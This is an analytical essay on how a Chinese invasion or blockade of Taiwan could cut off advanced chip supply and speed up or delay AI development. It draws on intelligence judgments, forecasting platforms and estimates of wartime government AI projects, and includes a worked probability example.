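Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and had over 70 percent of the contract chipmaking market in 2025, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Nvidia relies on Taiwan for more than chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin system depends on 150 suppliers there. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip.

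The American government wants to move chip production home. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a narrower goal of meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips, which Taiwan has called impossible. TSMC already has a plant in Arizona, but shortages of labour and water limit how fast it can expand there. In a separate analysis, the Stimson Center says the United States would probably need decades to develop advantages like Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers.

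China uses Taiwanese chips too, but it may be preparing to manage without them. Its regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this as a sign that China does not want Taiwan for its chip factories, and notes that China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race.

### The chance of a conflict

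In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, attributes this to an anti-corruption campaign that had delayed China's military preparations and to Beijing's wish to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expected the danger to rise after the election if the governing party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, won again.

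On Metaculus, the user casens (2022) asked, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* In November 2025, forecasters put the chance of an invasion by 2028 at 10 percent. On a related question, only 90 forecasters gave a full blockade a 40 percent chance by 2030 and a 70 percent chance by 2035. In a 2024 survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues, most of the American and Taiwanese experts also thought a blockade or a more limited quarantine was more likely than an invasion within five years.

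Specialists have become more worried about the longer term. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) surveyed nearly 450 experts about the next ten years. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that 70 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 percent two years earlier, though these figures are shares of respondents rather than probabilities of an attack.

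A blockade, or an invasion that the United States stayed out of, could cut off the supply of Taiwan's chips without being a great-power war. According to the American threat assessment quoted in the Taipei Times (2026), technology supply chains would be disrupted even without American involvement. The loss of Taiwan's chips is therefore more likely than a war in which the United States mobilises. A forecaster who gives both the same probability will overestimate the chance of a wartime speed-up.

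### How AI forecasts treat war

Many forecasts leave war out. That is reasonable if the forecaster says so, because the result is then a conditional forecast, which applies only if no war interferes. Otherwise, readers may assume the forecast already accounts for the possibility of war.

Other forecasts treat war as a result of competition over AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, AI companies automate their own research, and China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more computing power. The group has also run a four-hour exercise based on the scenario more than 30 times. According to its *About Us* page, each game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan,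 and a few escalate to a world war. The games can reveal ways an AI race might lead to war, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a war is to come first, because the race is already under way when each game begins.

War can also delay AI in these forecasts. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would arrive by 2043. They listed ten conditions for this, assigned each a probability assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities. They gave a 70 percent chance of avoiding "derailment" by war, which leaves a 30 percent chance that war would prevent such AI from arriving in time. They argued that even an invasion of Taiwan that did not spread would bring sanctions that shut down most of the world's AI chip production. They also thought AI progress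 would make war more likely, because a country such as Russia might fear losing its markets and military standing.

Their overall estimate was 0.4 percent. Removing war from the calculation raises it only to about 0.6 percent, so the other nine conditions account for most of their pessimism. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and the total is now mainly of historical interest. A separate weakness is that the calculation assumes a war either derails AI or has no effect. It leaves out the possibility that a war speeds AI up, and it ignores a delay from 2035 to 2040 because the technology still arrives before the deadline.

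### If the war comes first

The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters are wrong to assume that a war with China would be about AI, because China would have reasons to act against Taiwan even if its leaders ignored AI. They may see an opportunity that will close as growth slows and the population ages, and President Xi, who is in his seventies, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. China is building special landing barges and holding exercises around Taiwan that it could quickly turn into a blockade.

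When the essay appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Some of the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, into the 2030s. The likely dates for war and for advanced AI therefore overlapped. The essay's author, who claims no special knowledge of China, thought 22 percent was a little high and was asking forecasters to include the possibility of a war, not predicting one.

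The argument depends on AI arriving fairly late, and the author accepts that it matters less to people confident of superintelligence before 2030. The American officials' view that an invasion before 2028 is unlikely weakens it further, since a later war gives AI more time to arrive first. The claim about motives has held up well, and the Council on Foreign Relations agrees with it, though a forecaster can accept that claim and still disagree about the dates.

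The essay predicts that a war would slow AI almost everywhere by cutting access to computing power. Which side would suffer more is less certain. China would lose Taiwanese chips and probably the American ones it now buys or smuggles. The United States would still have the Arizona plant and Intel's factories. Chinese chip production is less advanced, but it might continue through a war unless the United States bombed the factories. If Taiwan's factories survived, China might also gain access to their output in a peace settlement, especially if American negotiators did not consider that access very valuable.

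A commenter on another post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, worries about the United States and China ending up with roughly equal computing power. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has enough of a lead to slow down if its AI turns out to have dangerous goals. If the two countries were level, either one would fall behind by pausing. Another commenter expects damage to trade and power grids to delay advanced AI in both countries. Both could be right, in which case advanced AI would arrive later but in a more dangerous race.

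### Replacing Taiwan's output

The essay cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These estimates of the damage to chip supply differ so much partly because they define it differently. A rival could match TSMC's best chip in the laboratory long before it could make that chip in sufficient numbers. The Stimson Center's "decades" refers to building an industry as large and efficient as Taiwan's, which is harder still.

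Even the shortest estimate would mean a large loss of computing power, because the supply has been growing so fast. According to a report summarised by the Taipei Times (2026), the computing power available for AI is equivalent to about 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate it would grow about sevenfold in 20 months. If factories outside Taiwan kept supplying a tenth of the usual additions, it would instead grow by about 60 percent, to less than a quarter of the level it would have reached in peacetime.

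That calculation assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at the same rate, which is doubtful because power supplies and investors' money are limited too. It also leaves out stocks of finished chips. AI progress would fall by less than three quarters, since researchers can find better methods on the computers they already have.

Know-how would probably be the hardest thing to replace, as it was for the American chemical firms that tried to copy BASF's ammonia process. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in what its engineers know, and only a few people have some of that knowledge. The United States has a better start than those chemical firms had, because people at the Arizona plant already make chips by TSMC's methods. China might capture the factories in Taiwan but be unable to run them without the engineers' cooperation.

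### A wartime state project

Leaders who had ignored AI before the war might come to see it as a way to win. The essay suggests that they could then start secret projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, with little room for safety research. It also predicts attacks on data centres and chip factories. If both sides did enough damage, advanced AI could arrive much later despite the extra effort.

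*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the best available estimate of the chance of such a project in the United States. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that the first AI system to make AI research ten times as fast would come from a government-led project. A project counted as government-led only if it let the government decide when to start and stop development, and then acquire the finished system to use as it chose. Close regulation of a private company did not count.

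On average, the participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the system, assuming someone in the United States built it by 2035. The professional forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. The most likely form was a consortium of laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 percent. A government laboratory and the nationalisation of a company each got 4 percent, and legal compulsion got 3 percent. If the government led the project, the participants gave a 46 percent chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control it.

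They were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The historical record they received could support almost any answer. Among 35 past American innovations, the government had led 78 percent of the very large projects but only 23 percent of earlier advances in AI. Metaculus forecasters, answering a slightly different question, put the chance of a government project at only 13 percent.

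None of these figures is a forecast of what would happen in a war. Participants gave the military threat from China among their main reasons for expecting a government project, and tight budgets and a preference for private enterprise among their main reasons against. A war would weaken both objections. Nobody has estimated the chance of a government project during a war, but it is probably well above 34 percent.

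A government could also speed up one project without any new chips by giving it computers taken from other users. If ten companies had equal computing power, putting all of it into one project would give that project ten times as much as any company had, equal to about 23 months of growth at the recent rate. That would roughly offset a 20-month break in supply, but only once, and only for the chosen project. The other nine companies' research would stop, as would their customers' use of the computers. The direction of AI research would change more than its total amount, as happened with American patenting in the Second World War.

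### A worked example

A forecaster can combine these possibilities by estimating an arrival date for each and weighting the dates by probability. In an invented example, a technology is ten years away at the peacetime pace, and there is a 25 percent chance of a war that starts soon. Such a war has a 30 percent chance of speeding up progress and a 70 percent chance of slowing it. If it speeds up progress, the pace rises to 1.5 times normal for the three years the war lasts. That produces 4.5 years of progress, so the technology arrives 1.5 years early. If it slows progress, the pace halves for five years, which produces only 2.5 years of progress and delays the technology by 2.5 years.

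| Outcome | Probability | Years until the technology arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 75% | 10 |
| War that speeds up progress | 7.5% | 8.5 |
| War that slows progress | 17.5% | 12.5 |

The average effect is:

0.25 × (0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 1.5) = 0.325 years

The average delay is only about four months, but none of the three outcomes has a delay of that length, and the two kinds of war lead to dates four years apart. Someone planning safety research would do better to prepare for each outcome than for the average.

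With these numbers, war delays the technology on average unless the chance of a speed-up is above 62.5 percent. The delay also depends on when the war begins. If the slow period began in year eight, the remaining two years of peacetime work would take four years at half speed, so the delay would be two years instead of 2.5. A war that began after the technology arrived would not change the date.

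A conditional forecast is easy to misread as an estimate of what the condition causes. Metaculus users gave a 10 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan if China renounced force against the island, and 41 percent if it did not. Only 19 people took part, and even if they were right, renouncing force might itself prevent very little, because a government willing to do so would probably not have been planning an invasion.

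The same problem affects forecasts of AI if rapid progress makes war more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years away. The chance of an early war is 40 percent if AI is near and 10 percent if it is far off, and any war delays AI by two years. AI then arrives after an average of 9 years in cases with a war and 11 in cases without one. War appears to bring AI forward by two years even though it delays AI by two years. To find the effect of war, a forecaster has to compare the dates with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

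### AI that does research

In past wars, the supply of trained scientists limited how fast governments could expand research. AI that can do research would loosen this limit, because a government could run as many copies of a capable system as its computers allowed. Chips would then be the scarce resource, and a war over Taiwan would cut off their supply.

Many AI chips are already in use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million AI processors. Running the most advanced reasoning models of early 2026, these could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February that output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found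 the right way to use them. Stronger models have since appeared, which makes the first explanation weaker.

Pruet and colleagues also consider a hypothetical case in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, navies would have advances that would have taken a century at the old pace, and might be able to find missile submarines that their owners had expected to stay hidden for decades. The paper lists when and how AI will speed up military science among the main uncertainties. A tenfold speed-up would be far larger than any wartime speed-up in the historical record, including that of the atomic bomb.

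The speed-up would be smaller where research depends on physical work. Suppose half of a ten-year project is analysis and design, and the other half is building and testing. If AI does the first half ten times as fast, that half takes six months and the whole project still takes five and a half years. Mobilisation could shorten the second half, as it has for drone makers in Ukraine. Armed forces also have to learn to use what AI produces. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that advances are no use to a military that cannot absorb them.

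A country that relied on AI for its research would also have more to lose from an attack. If AI had made research ten times as fast, the country would lose nine years of progress at the old pace for every year without it. Refugee physicists could resume their work in Britain and the United States, but a data centre cannot be evacuated, and copying its AI to another country helps only if that country has enough chips to run it.
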